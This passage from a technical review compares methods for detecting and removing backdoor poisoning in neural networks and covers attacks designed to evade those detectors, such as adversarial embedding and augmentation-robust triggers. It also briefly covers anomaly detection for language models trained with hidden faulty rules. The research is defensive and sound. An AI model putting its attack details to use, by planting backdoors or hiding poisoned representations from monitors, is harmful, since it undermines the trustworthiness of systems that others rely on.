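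Spectral signatures failed abruptly in these attacks. For one kind of adversarial change, they removed all the poisoned samples when there were 250 but only 1 when there were 125, while the attack success rate fell only from 93.2% to 84.3%. The covariance formula allows for such a sudden change, since the top singular vector turns away from the direction of the gap once natural variation in some other direction exceeds the variance the gap adds.

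### What each step adds

Hayase and colleagues tested SPECTRE's components by running it without whitening, then with whitening based on the ordinary covariance of the class. The table gives the number of poisoned samples each version removed.

| Attack | Poisoned samples | No whitening | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
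| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Stripes | 250 | 2 | 105 | 248 |
| Two sets of stripes, split | 500 | 457 | 407 | 493 |
| Two sets of stripes, split | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Real deer, blended | 250 | 246 | 239 | 250 |

Even without whitening, looking at several directions sometimes helps a lot. The first version removed 457 of the 500 samples with split stripes and 246 of the 250 blended deer, compared with 176 and 47 found using the top singular vector alone. But it found almost nothing in the pixel and stripe attacks when there was little poison.

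Ordinary whitening did better than expected from the argument about random directions. This is probably because, once all directions are equalised, the quantum-entropy score is close to squared distance from the centre, and poisoned samples can still be unusually far out. However, the poison inflates the covariance used for whitening, which pulls those samples closer to the centre than they should be. In the two-dimensional example, ordinary whitening reduces their distance from 5 units to about 3.2. Robust whitening avoids this, and the difference between the two methods is greatest when few samples are poisoned.

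### Why the 2018 results looked better

When Tran and colleagues used the same type of network, at most 57 of 250 poisoned images survived removal, but 147 survived in Hayase's one-pixel attack. The strength of the backdoor can't explain this difference, because several of the 2018 attacks had success rates close to 89%, and at most 14 images survived in those.

The choice of classes explains part of the difference between the two papers' results. Hayase and colleagues describe trucks labelled "deer" as following the earlier paper, but that pair isn't among the eight that Tran and colleagues list. The list does include trucks labelled "bird" and horses labelled "deer", and in both cases at most one of 250 poisoned images survived filtering. When Hayase's team tried nine other pairs, each with 500 samples poisoned by a one-pixel trigger, every attack succeeded at least 95% of the time, but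 the number of poisoned samples that spectral signatures removed ranged from 195 (cars labelled "horse") to 491 (cats labelled "ship"). SPECTRE removed at least 493 for every pair, so the poisoned samples were separated from the clean ones each time, but not always along the top direction.

Some of the contrast remains unexplained. With 500 poisoned images, Tran's method never left more than 7 on this type of network, while at least 9 remained for every one of Hayase's pairs. Tran and colleagues also used triggers shaped like an X or an L, which may leave a stronger trace than one pixel. They chose their layer by how much poison the method removed there, which a defender could not do. Neither paper varies these factors one at a time.

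### What robust whitening assumes

SPECTRE had no proof of its own in 2021. Wang and colleagues supplied one the next year, for clean and poisoned representations that both follow normal distributions. They show that filtering cuts the poisoned share sharply if

$$\lVert\Sigma_D^{-1/2}\Delta\rVert \ge c\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon) + \xi}$$

where ξ bounds how much the poisoned samples vary after whitening and *c* is a constant the proof doesn't specify. The left side is the gap in units of clean variation along its own direction. Tran's condition instead used the largest variation in any direction, and at 5% poison it required a gap of 11 such standard deviations. The new requirement also grows much more slowly as poison becomes rarer.

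The proof does not cover all the experiments. It assumes that ξ is below 1, meaning that poisoned samples vary less than clean ones in every direction. Hayase and colleagues observed the opposite in many directions in the one-pixel attack with 500 samples. The proof also requires about *d*²/ε³ samples. Even for 20 dimensions and 5% poison, that is more than three million, ignoring constants, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000. The normality assumption matters in practice too, since extreme values of clean samples in the lower directions made a large *k* fail.

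The defender also has to guess the poison fraction, which determines how strict the robust estimate is and how many samples to remove. If the guess is too low, some poison stays in the data. Hayase and colleagues gave every defence the true number of poisoned samples. In three pixel attacks, removing up to twice that number made little difference to the share of poison caught, but this tested only the number removed, not the strictness of the estimate.

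A few missed samples rarely matter in a single training run, but they matter more when a network keeps training on new data from many contributors. Wang and colleagues trained a digit classifier this way for 1,200 rounds, with 15% of contributors malicious, and used a version of SPECTRE to filter contributors in every round. The attack success rate still reached 99%, because a little poison got past the filter in each round and its effect accumulated.

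SPECTRE also failed on some ordinary attacks with other class pairs. With 125 poisoned samples split among three trigger pixels, it removed none of the deer labelled "automobile" and only one of the dogs labelled "cat", although both backdoors worked on more than half of triggered images. Removing as many images as SPECTRE did, but at random from the target class, would have caught four or five poisoned ones. Hayase and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the poisoned and clean representations had already merged in an earlier layer, which would mean they really didn't separate in the last one. SPECTRE may also have picked the wrong class. Qi and colleagues later designed poison to suppress the separation itself, and *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) describes an attack that SPECTRE detected on some datasets and missed on others.

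A defender with trusted data can skip the robust estimate. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained others. They whitened the activations using the covariance from trusted prompts and applied the quantum-entropy score. The average area under the detection curve was 0.936 for Mistral 7B and 0.791 for Llama 3.1 8B. Their detectors did best on tasks where a flat boundary could separate the two kinds of prompt.

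## From 2021: when the poisoned cluster appears in training and what becomes of it

The detectors described so far examine a network that has finished training, but Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, studied what happens during training. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and plotted the average loss on poisoned and clean samples after every epoch, or pass through the data. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned samples was almost zero after two epochs. The other three took longer, but in all nine the loss fell faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones. The loss on poisoned samples also fell faster when the attack was stronger or more of the data was poisoned.

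These curves describe the network's output, but they also have some bearing on the representation. A sample's loss depends only on its representation and its label, so two images labelled "bird" with different losses must have different representations. However, Li and colleagues averaged the loss over all clean samples, not just the birds. The argument also works only early in training, because once both losses are near zero, they no longer help to tell the groups apart.

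### Holding back the clean samples

Li and colleagues found that discarding the samples with the lowest loss after, say, five epochs fails as a defence. Some poisoned samples still have a high loss at that point, and for certain attacks 50 or 100 of them are enough to install the backdoor. After about 20 epochs, many clean samples also have a low loss.

Their method therefore widens the difference. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, it replaces each sample's loss ℓ with

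$$\mathrm{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell, \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the training label a probability of about 61%. Below that point, the sign of the loss flips, so training pushes the loss back up. Clean samples stay near this threshold. Poisoned samples fall below it because, Li and colleagues argue, their loss drops much faster. The method then isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. For the remaining 80 epochs, it minimises the loss on all other samples and maximises it on the isolated ones, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target class.

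Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, this lowered the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 83.6% to 84.8%. The highest remaining success rate was 29.8%, for an attack that combines features of several classes. When a patch attack poisoned half the dataset, isolating 1% of the data still reduced the success rate from 100% to 5.0%.

When Li and colleagues used activation clustering or spectral signatures to choose the 1%, both methods did well on two attacks and poorly on four. They attribute the poor results to triggers that cover the whole image. But in the dirty-label attacks, poisoned examples made up about half the target class, and both methods' selection rules are unreliable at that proportion. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the clusters themselves.

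Learning speed only partly distinguishes poisoned samples from clean ones in text classifiers too. *SEEP* (2024) reports that most poisoned samples get high confidence throughout training, but so do some clean ones. It therefore uses training behaviour only to pick seed samples, 1% of the data, and finds the remaining poisoned samples by repeatedly searching for the seeds' nearest neighbours among the representations.

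### Data that do not help each other

Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, split the data without inspecting representations at all. They start from the idea that training on marked planes does not help a network to classify clean images, and the reverse. For two sets *S* and *T*, let ε(*S*|*T*) be the average error on *S* after training on a random share of *S* and *T* combined, and let ε(*S*) be the error when the training samples come from *S* alone. *T* is incompatible with *S* if

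$$\varepsilon(S) \le \varepsilon(S \mid T)$$

Suppose that every subset of the clean data is incompatible with every subset of the poisoned data, in both directions. Then the smallest subset with the lowest possible error ε(*S*) must be entirely clean or entirely poisoned. A mixed subset's error is a weighted average of the errors on its clean and poisoned parts, and training on each part alone would give an error on that part that is at least as low. At least one part is therefore a smaller subset whose error is no higher than that of the whole.

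Searching every subset of a training set is infeasible, so the algorithm approximates the search. It trains on a sample of the data, keeps the images with the lowest loss, and repeats, keeping a smaller share each time, until a small subset remains. It removes that subset and starts again on the rest. Finally, it trains a network on each subset, and each network votes for every subset on which it gets more than half the labels right. Each vote is weighted by the size of the subset the network was trained on, so the method requires most of the data to be clean.

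On CIFAR-10, poisoning the training data lowered accuracy on clean images for all the attacks tested. When the poison was marked planes labelled "bird", accuracy fell mainly on planes. The defence brought the attack success rate below 1% in 134 of 165 scenarios. It succeeded in 22 of the 24 scenarios with a patch and a single source class. The best of three rival methods, which included activation clustering and spectral signatures, succeeded in 5 of those 24. Clean accuracy was about 91%, compared with 93% for training on unpoisoned data.

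Incompatibility doesn't imply two clusters, however. Planes wrongly labelled "bird" would probably hurt accuracy on planes even without a patch.

### When the trigger is not the easiest thing to learn

Most of these attacks send every triggered input to one class. An all-to-all attack shifts each class to the next, so a triggered plane is labelled a car and a triggered car is labelled a bird. The trigger alone doesn't determine the label, so the network has to recognise the plane before it can apply the rule, and it can hardly learn the backdoor before the ordinary task. An untargeted attack gives triggered images random labels, which leaves no rule for predicting any particular label.

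In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested a patch attack and WaNet, which warps the image slightly. Within ten epochs, the success rates of the ordinary versions rose rapidly towards 100%, while those of the all-to-all and untargeted versions stayed below clean accuracy. Incompatibility clustering was also less effective against all-to-all attacks. In Jin and colleagues' tests, it stopped all 12 attacks that sent every class to one target but only 8 of 12 all-to-all attacks, and all four failures came at the two higher poisoning rates.

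### The cluster from epoch to epoch

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence about the cluster in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*. They trained networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs and plotted the last hidden layer with t-SNE at several stages. They poisoned 10% of the data, except in the label-consistent attack, where they poisoned 25% of the target class. That attack leaves labels unchanged and adds adversarial changes and corner patches to the images.

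| Attack | Poisoned samples early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Quickly form a distinct cluster | Still distinct, now divided into subclusters |
| Blended image | Quickly form a compact cluster | A small, detached cluster |
| WaNet | Mixed with clean samples | A separate but loose cluster |
| Label-consistent | Scattered among the clean clusters | Merged into the target class |

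For the patch, the cluster therefore appears around when the loss falls. WaNet seems to follow a different order. Its attack success rate rose within ten epochs in Hou's experiments, but its samples separated only later in Liu's. If both findings hold in a single training run, a backdoor can work before its cluster is visible. However, the two teams trained their networks differently, and Liu's plots don't show the attack success rate.

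Liu and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between input and representation, which measures how well one could identify an image from its representation. It would be zero if every triggered image mapped to the same point. For the blended trigger, it fell almost to zero by the end of training, as one would expect under trigger dominance. For the patch, it stayed above the level of clean classes, and Liu and colleagues attribute the subclusters to surviving features of the original images.

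At a 1% poisoning rate, the mutual information for both the blended trigger and WaNet quickly fell to near zero. The estimates depend on noise that Liu and colleagues added inside the network, so differences much smaller than the noise barely affect them. A network trained without noise may keep more of the original image than these figures suggest.

The result for label-consistent attacks is disputed. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) shows that the poisoned samples of one such attack form their own cluster after ordinary training, but not after training without labels. SPECTRE had also removed every poisoned sample in the more successful attacks of this type, so the poisoned and clean samples may merge only in the plot.

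### What neural collapse predicts

A cluster that is present when training normally stops could still vanish if training continued. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho reported that once a classifier labels all its training samples correctly, further training shrinks the variation within each class towards zero. They called this neural collapse. The class means meanwhile become equally long and equally far apart in angle. The usual measure of the shrinking is

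$$\mathrm{NC1} = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_{within}\,\Sigma_{between}^{\dagger}\big)$$

where *K* is the number of classes, $\Sigma_{within}$ is the average covariance inside a class and $\Sigma_{between}$ is the covariance of the class means. The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which here works like division.

The simplest theory of collapse assumes that a network can send any image to any point. For given last-layer weights, training then chooses each bird's representation *h* to minimise

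$$-\log p_{bird}(h) + c\,\lVert h\rVert^2$$

where the second term, with *c* positive, penalises long vectors. This function is strictly convex, so it has a single minimum, and the picture itself appears nowhere in it. All 5,500 images labelled "bird" should end at the same point, marked planes included, and the second cluster should disappear. Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization-Dilation*, prove that collapse is the best solution in a model of this kind with non-negative activations. They also cite experiments in which collapse occurred with completely random labels, so the images in a class need not have anything in common.

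Two groups within a class can stay separate while the class collapses. If they are 5 units apart, each with a standard deviation of 1, and training shrinks all distances within the class a hundredfold, their variance falls by a factor of 10,000 but their silhouette score doesn't change.

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) studied groups that share a label, though without a backdoor. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as planes with dogs, and trained a network on the five labels. The network collapsed by the usual measures, but each pair still contained two visible clusters, even after 1,000 epochs. Clustering within each pair recovered the original classes well enough for a linear classifier trained on the recovered labels to reach over 93% accuracy on the ten-class test set. Grouping by original class also appeared earlier in training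 than grouping by assigned label.

Groups within a class separate more clearly when they look more different. In CIFAR-100, which sorts 100 classes into 20 natural families, bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed, but both separated from buses and trains. With randomly merged classes, the separation was much clearer. By this reasoning, the poisoned cluster should survive, because a plane with a patch differs from a bird at least as much as a plane differs from a dog. But Yang and colleagues saw the effect in two network designs and not in VGG. Tran and colleagues had used spectral signatures to find most of the poison in VGG in 2018, so a trigger may leave a separate group where ordinary subclasses don't, unless training ended before the collapse in Tran's networks.

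Yang and colleagues also prove that a small network trained on artificial data with far more dimensions than samples separates two groups that have the same label. The proof covers only a limited number of training steps, so it does not show what happens after long training.

### Collapse in backdoored networks

Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, measured collapse in networks with real backdoors. On CIFAR-10, they trained for 350 epochs, about 230 of them after the training error had reached zero, and found no significant difference in NC1 between clean and backdoored networks. On CIFAR-100, NC1 was 0.892 without poison, 0.917 with 1% and 0.883 with 5%, which shows no clear trend, although their text describes collapse as weaker there. The traffic signs gave a large effect:

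| Share of GTSRB poisoned | NC1 | Samples whose nearest class mean disagrees with the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.157 | 0.0% |
| 5% | 1.348 | 1.7% |
| 10% | 2.254 | 6.9% |
| 20% | 5.062 | 16.8% |

A second group that stays separate would raise NC1, but that can't be the whole explanation. The last column averages over 43 classes, so if the poison disturbed only the target class, the average could not exceed 1/43, or 2.3%. It exceeds that at the higher poisoning rates, so the poison must have disturbed other classes too.

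The null result on CIFAR-10 doesn't show that the groups merged, either. NC1 averages over all ten classes, which dilutes any gap in the target class. Its pseudo-inverse also restricts the measurement to the nine directions that the class means span, so a gap lying mostly outside them would barely change NC1.

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) comes closer to the question by plotting poisoned CIFAR-10 images, which concentrate towards the target class's mean and vary less than clean classes do, but it does not quantify the effect of the remaining deviation. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026), which attacks a language model that reasons in vectors instead of words, reports that NC1 fell steadily during training while the attack success rate rose and fell. None of these studies measures the distance between poisoned and clean members of the target class as collapse proceeds. The prediction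 that the two groups merge has therefore been tested only indirectly, and the result of the closest test, Yang's, was evidence against it.

### Further training on clean data

The effect of fine-tuning a backdoored network on clean images varies widely. In Gu, Javidi and colleagues' tests, ordinary fine-tuning with clean data amounting to 5% of the training set reduced the success rate of a patch attack on CIFAR-10 from 95.1% to 10.0% on average. With 1%, the rate fell to 22.0%, with a standard deviation of 25 points between runs. For a vision transformer attacked with a trigger tuned to its neurons, the success rate stayed at 100% after fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of a network after removing the 20% of the data they had isolated, the success rate fell only from 100% to 99.1%, though some poison may have remained in their data.

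One reason for the persistence may be that training on clean images does little to change the network's response to the trigger. In the street-sign backdoor of 2017, some neurons were active only when the trigger was present. If a neuron's activation is zero on every clean image, the gradient for its outgoing weights is also zero, and only weight decay can shrink them. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) describes the backdoored network as being in a region of low backdoor loss that is hard to leave with ordinary fine-tuning.

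*Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) examined how fine-tuning affects the cluster when the trigger is blended. At a 10% poisoning rate, triggered and clean representations were clearly separated in a t-SNE plot, and retraining the last linear layer was enough to remove the backdoor. At 1% they overlapped, and still did after ordinary fine-tuning. Only training that forced larger changes in the feature extractor separated them.

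That last separation differs from the one found in 2018, because once the backdoor fails, the network classifies marked planes as planes again. "Tangled" may be too strong, since SPECTRE had found nearly all of Qi's blended samples at a much lower poisoning rate.

Poison can also enter during fine-tuning. *ASSET* (2023) reports that poisoned samples are harder to distinguish from clean ones when a pretrained network is fine-tuned on them than when a network is trained on them from scratch.

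## From 2022: training with labels and training without them

A marked plane carries the label "bird", and that label gives training a reason to make the patch count. Self-supervised learning takes this reason away. The network receives images without labels and learns from a task built out of the images themselves. In contrastive learning, a common form, training makes two copies of each image, called views, using random alterations (augmentations) such as cropping, flipping and changing the colours. The network learns to give both views of an image similar representations and to keep different images apart. SimCLR, a widely used method, does this by minimising

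$$-\log\frac{\exp(z\cdot z^+/\tau)}{\exp(z\cdot z^+/\tau)+\sum_j\exp(z\cdot z_j/\tau)}$$

Here *z* and $z^+$ are vectors computed from the two views, the $z_j$ come from other images, and τ is a constant. Two crops of a plane usually share some wing or sky, so the network learns to represent these features, and images of planes end up near each other even though training used no labels. A user can then add a last layer and train it on labelled images.

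### Features first, labels second

In 2022 Huang, Li and colleagues argued in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* that the poisoned cluster is mostly due to end-to-end supervised training, in which the labels shape every layer at once. They argued that a large network has enough spare capacity to learn the trigger, and that training on the labels makes it group the poisoned samples together and connect them to the target class.

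If a patched plane is labelled "bird" in the training set, the patch has to outweigh the evidence that the picture shows a plane. *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning* (Wang, Karami and colleagues, 2022) gives a lower bound on the patch's effect for a linear classifier. If the classifier matches every training label by at least some margin, and would also classify the same plane without its patch as "plane" by at least that margin, the patch must shift the score towards "bird" by at least twice the margin. If the patched plane had kept the label "plane", the patch would not have needed to shift the score at all.

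Huang and colleagues trained one network on poisoned CIFAR-10 with labels and another without labels, using SimCLR, and plotted the poisoned samples with t-SNE. With labels, the samples formed their own cluster under both a patch attack and the label-consistent attack. With SimCLR, they lay close to images of their true class. Triggered planes are still separate from birds in such a network, but only because planes in general are, and the trigger no longer creates a separate group.

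Their defence uses this in three stages. It first trains the feature extractor with SimCLR, then freezes it and trains the last layer on all the labels, including the poisoned ones. A marked plane now looks like a plane to the extractor but carries the label "bird", so its loss tends to stay high. Finally, the defence keeps the labels of the half of the data with the lowest loss, discards the other labels, and fine-tunes the whole network on both halves. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10.

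| | Patch | Blended image | WaNet | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 98.3% | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| All three stages, but features learned with labels | 100% | 99.9% | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| SimCLR features and a new last layer only | 5.2% | 12.2% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| Full defence | 1.0% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The third row is the most informative about the representation. Its last layer was trained on every poisoned label and still barely picked up the backdoor, so the trigger can't have been easy to read from the frozen features. Clean accuracy was only about 82% at that stage, so some of the remaining attack successes are probably ordinary errors. The full defence raised clean accuracy to between 91% and 92.4%, compared with 94% to 95% for the undefended networks.

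Huang and colleagues also tried to break the result by optimising a trigger as large as the image so that poisoned samples would cluster even under self-supervised training. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time against ordinary training and 1.0% against the defence. They think the trigger was fitted to one network and lost its effect when the defender trained another from a new random start.

Wang, Karami and colleagues discard an image if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours in SimCLR's space. With 1,000 poisoned samples in CIFAR-10, this left 3.2% of them and 89% of the clean images. The remaining 32 or so poisoned images were enough to give a retrained network an attack success rate of 68.9%. The rate fell to 4.2% when the team also relabelled the most confidently rejected images with their neighbours' class.

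Images gather by class because SimCLR's training matches views that share content. Training without labels is not enough to produce this arrangement. When the same team replaced SimCLR with an autoencoder, which also uses no labels but learns to reproduce its input, the filter threw out 78% of the clean images.

### Which attacks leave the source class

Sabolić, Grubišić and Šegvić (2024), in *Backdoor Defense through Self-Supervised and Generative Learning*, looked at more attacks and found two patterns. Attacks they call non-disruptive leave poisoned samples near their source class in SimCLR's space. These include patches, blended images, WaNet and triggers generated separately for each image. On CIFAR-10, they found that adding a patch moved an image very little compared with the usual distances between images. Disruptive attacks push poisoned samples away from all the clean data. The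 two examples are the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10 and a strong patch attack, with an Apple logo as the trigger, on 30 ImageNet classes.

The defence fits a separate probability density $p_y$ to the representations of each labelled class *y*, using normalizing flows (invertible networks that turn a complicated distribution into a simple one). If marked planes sit among the planes but carry the label "bird", the bird density has to stretch to cover them, and so it gives unusually high values to images from other classes. That identifies a non-disruptive attack. To find a disruptive one, the defence looks for a class in which more than 5% of the samples have almost no density under any other class. Within the suspect class it then computes

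$$s(z)=\frac{p_{bird}(z)}{\max_{y\ne bird}p_y(z)}$$

A marked plane that still resembles planes has a low ratio because its denominator is large. The ratio is high for a disruptive sample, since only the bird density was fitted to it and the denominator is therefore tiny.

Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate after cleaning and retraining was 0.48%. For four non-disruptive attacks at a 10% poisoning rate, using the densities to relabel images also restored the original class for 88% to 93% of the relabelled images. This is more direct evidence of surviving source content than a plot is.

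Sabolić and colleagues then swapped the feature extractor. With features learned from the poisoned labels, the blended attack had a success rate of 76.4%. With CLIP, which had trained on captioned images from outside the poisoned dataset, the rate fell to 0.9%, about the same as with SimCLR. A triggered image therefore seems to stay near its source class in any good feature extractor that has not learned the trigger, and self-supervised training on poisoned data is one way to get such an extractor.

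The two teams disagree about the label-consistent attack. Huang and colleagues found its samples scattered across different areas of SimCLR's feature space, and reasoned that the adversarial changes make a bird resemble other classes. Sabolić and colleagues found them entirely separate from the clean data. Differences in the triggers may explain the disagreement, though neither team tested this. Huang's team used a single 2 × 2 square, while Sabolić's put a 3 × 3 grid in all four corners, so two random crops of an image were much more likely to each contain a copy. Contrastive training favors features that both crops share, so it would be more likely to represent Sabolić's trigger.

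### A trigger that both views share

Attackers have used the same mechanism on purpose. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) described what they believed to be the first backdoor attacks on this kind of training. The attacker has no labels to change, so they poison the data by adding the trigger to pictures of the target class, such as a patch on a picture of a bird. If the attack works, the trained network gives a picture of a plane with the same patch features close to those of birds.

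Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, explain the link with a simple model. Let *x* be a bird, *r* the trigger, and suppose the representation of the marked bird is a mixture, (1 − α)*f*(*x*) + α*f*(*r*). With a plus sign for the second view, the similarity that training tries to increase is

$$(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)\cdot f(x^+)+\alpha^2 f(r)\cdot f(r^+)+\alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)\cdot f(r^+)+f(r)\cdot f(x^+)\big]$$

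The last term pulls the trigger's representation towards that of birds, but only if the trigger is still present in the views. The term's weight is greatest at α = 1/2 and zero at α = 0 and α = 1.

Whether a trigger survives cropping matters a great deal. The researchers poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with three triggers and trained networks with three self-supervised methods. The third trigger strengthens certain frequencies, which adds a faint repeating pattern across the whole image, so every crop contains some of it. Random guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

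| Trigger | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in a fixed corner | 10.5% | 11.2% | 10.7% |
| Patch in a random position | 33.2% | 46.2% | 53.1% |
| Frequency pattern | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |

*Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) arranges each poisoned image so that random cropping tends to put the trigger in one view and a reference picture in the other. Training the network to match the two views then directly makes its representations of the trigger and the reference picture more similar.

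### The same poison with and without labels

Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) come closest to a matched comparison in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*. They added the frequency trigger to 1% of the training data, all correctly labelled and from the target class. They then trained the same type of network with and without labels, choosing training lengths that gave similar clean accuracy.

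In networks trained with labels, the poisoned samples formed a separate cluster in a t-SNE plot even though they all really belonged to the target class, so the cluster doesn't depend on wrong labels. In networks trained without labels, the poisoned samples overlapped with the clean ones. The team also measured what share of the nearest neighbours of clean target-class images were poisoned. In the supervised networks, this share was no higher than for an unrelated class. In one contrastive network trained on CIFAR-100, it was about 31%, as high as the share of clean neighbours from the target class.

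Detectors that look for a separate group therefore did worse on the contrastive network. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, SCAn caught 66.5% of the poisoned samples in the supervised network and 28.0% in the contrastive one. Activation clustering gave the target class a lower silhouette score than some clean classes. With a randomly placed patch, however, SCAn's rates were 71.8% and 63.3%, so the size of the difference depends on the trigger.

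Learning speed was also little help in finding poisoned images under contrastive training. When the method from *Anti-Backdoor Learning* isolated 1% of the data, it caught 92.8% of the poison in the supervised case but only 2.4% in the contrastive one, where the loss on poisoned and clean images fell at a similar pace. A low contrastive loss means only that an image's two views match, which can happen as easily for a clean image as for one with a trigger.

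The overlap is partly a condition of the attack's success. A supervised network can put marked planes anywhere, because the last layer learns from their labels to call that place "bird". If the last layer learns only from clean images, as it does for some of these tests, nothing teaches it about a separate cluster, and a triggered plane gets the target label only if it lands where birds already are. Li, Pang and colleagues varied the size of a randomly placed patch, with these attack success rates on 32 × 32 images:

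| Patch width | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| 5 pixels | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
| 10 pixels | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| 15 pixels | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 20 pixels | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

As the trigger grew, the success rates of supervised attacks reached about 100% and stayed there. Those of contrastive attacks fell far below chance, which suggests that large patches moved triggered images entirely outside the target class's region. For the frequency trigger, the share of poisoned neighbours rose and fell with the success rate, as expected from the α(1 − α) term. Surveying only successful contrastive backdoors therefore more or less guarantees finding overlap.

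Even then, triggered inputs were much closer to one another than the members of any clean class were. On a scale where the average distance between triggered inputs is 0, the tightest clean class scored 0.56. A dense cluster of triggered inputs inside the bird region gives many birds poisoned neighbours and looks like overlap in a plot, but a density-based clustering algorithm can find it. DBSCAN found 96.6% of the poisoned samples but also flagged 10.2% of clean images. OPTICS, a slower, related algorithm that handles varying densities, found 99.6% and flagged no clean images.

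Other work reports no overlap between triggered and clean samples. *IPBA* (2025), which studies self-supervised training spread over many participants, plots triggered inputs from two attacks, WaNet and BadEncoder, far from clean images. *DSBA* (2026) describes current attacks similarly. BadEncoder's attacker tampers with the encoder itself, so its result is little evidence about the effect of poisoned data. The WaNet result is odd because *IPBA* also shows WaNet's triggered images overlapping with ordinary augmented ones. If both plots come from comparable networks, augmented images must also lie far from unaltered ones, and part of the distance would come from altering the image rather than from the backdoor.

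### What labels account for

Labels are one cause of the separate cluster. A fixed corner patch that contrastive training ignores becomes a strong feature once it predicts a label. In the matched comparison, the same poisoned images formed a separate group when the network was trained with labels and sat inside the target class when it was trained without them. But triggered inputs can also group tightly without labels, as they did in the dense cluster in contrastive networks and the label-consistent group that Sabolić's team found. In both kinds of training, the network seems to represent a trigger only if doing so helps it meet the training objective. Almost any consistent trigger can help predict a label, but a trigger helps match augmented views only if it survives the augmentation.

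It is still unclear how much of the contrast is due to augmentation. Huang and colleagues used random crops and flips when training with labels, and added colour distortion and blur when training without them. They expected these stronger alterations to damage the trigger. *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning* (2023) likewise treats random augmentation as a possible way to weaken a backdoor. Huang's two networks also trained for different lengths of time, 200 and 1,000 passes. The plots included all the poisoned samples for the supervised network but only 30% for the other, which would make any remaining cluster look thinner.

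Supervised contrastive learning would be a better control, because it still matches views but also uses labels. Wang, Karami and colleagues trained their final classifiers this way. A patch trigger had a 98.4% attack success rate on their undefended network. If that network was trained the same way, then a network can learn a backdoor from labels even under a contrastive loss. They didn't report which augmentations they used at that stage or where the poisoned samples lay in feature space.

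The type of trigger also matters under supervised training. In the same experiments, activation clustering stopped a patch and a small blended pattern but not a faint pattern added to the whole image, which still had a 100% attack success rate after filtering. The team's explanation is that a global pattern can move an image close to clean members of the target class. Huang's label-consistent samples formed a visible cluster in the supervised plot, yet activation clustering removed none of the 1,250 in the detection test.

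The pattern may change with the poisoning rate. In Sabolić's tables, the logo attack on ImageNet appears to count as non-disruptive at 1% and 5% and as disruptive from 10% upwards, perhaps because the network is more likely to learn to represent the logo when more training images contain it. At 0.1% on CIFAR-10, their defence missed the target class and the attack still succeeded 99.1% of the time.

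The poisoning rate can also distort a measurement. For two attacks designed to suppress separation, the densities assigned only 42.1% and 36.5% of relabelled images to their original class, and Sabolić and colleagues concluded that these attacks make poisoned samples more like the target class. But the attacks poisoned 1% of the data, about 500 images, while the method relabels 15% of the target class, about 825 images. At least 325 of the relabelled images were therefore clean, and any new label for them was wrong. This limited the score to about 61%, regardless of where the poisoned samples lay.

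## 2019 to 2023: attacks designed to remove the separation

In 2018, Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way to evade activation clustering. The difficulty depends on what the attacker controls. An attacker who trains the network and then hands it over can add a training penalty for any detectable difference between the representations of clean and triggered inputs. An attacker who can only add images to someone else's training set has to find images that make ordinary training produce overlapping representations.

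### Penalising the difference during training

Tan and Shokri's attack, in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, assumes control of training. A second network, the discriminator, receives a representation and guesses whether it came from a clean or a triggered image. The classifier then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{class} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{disc}$$

where the first term is its ordinary loss on clean and triggered images, the second is the discriminator's loss, and λ sets the balance. Because of the minus sign, the classifier's objective improves when the discriminator guesses badly. The discriminator keeps learning too, so each difference it discovers becomes one that training pushes the classifier to remove. Tan and Shokri call this adversarial embedding.

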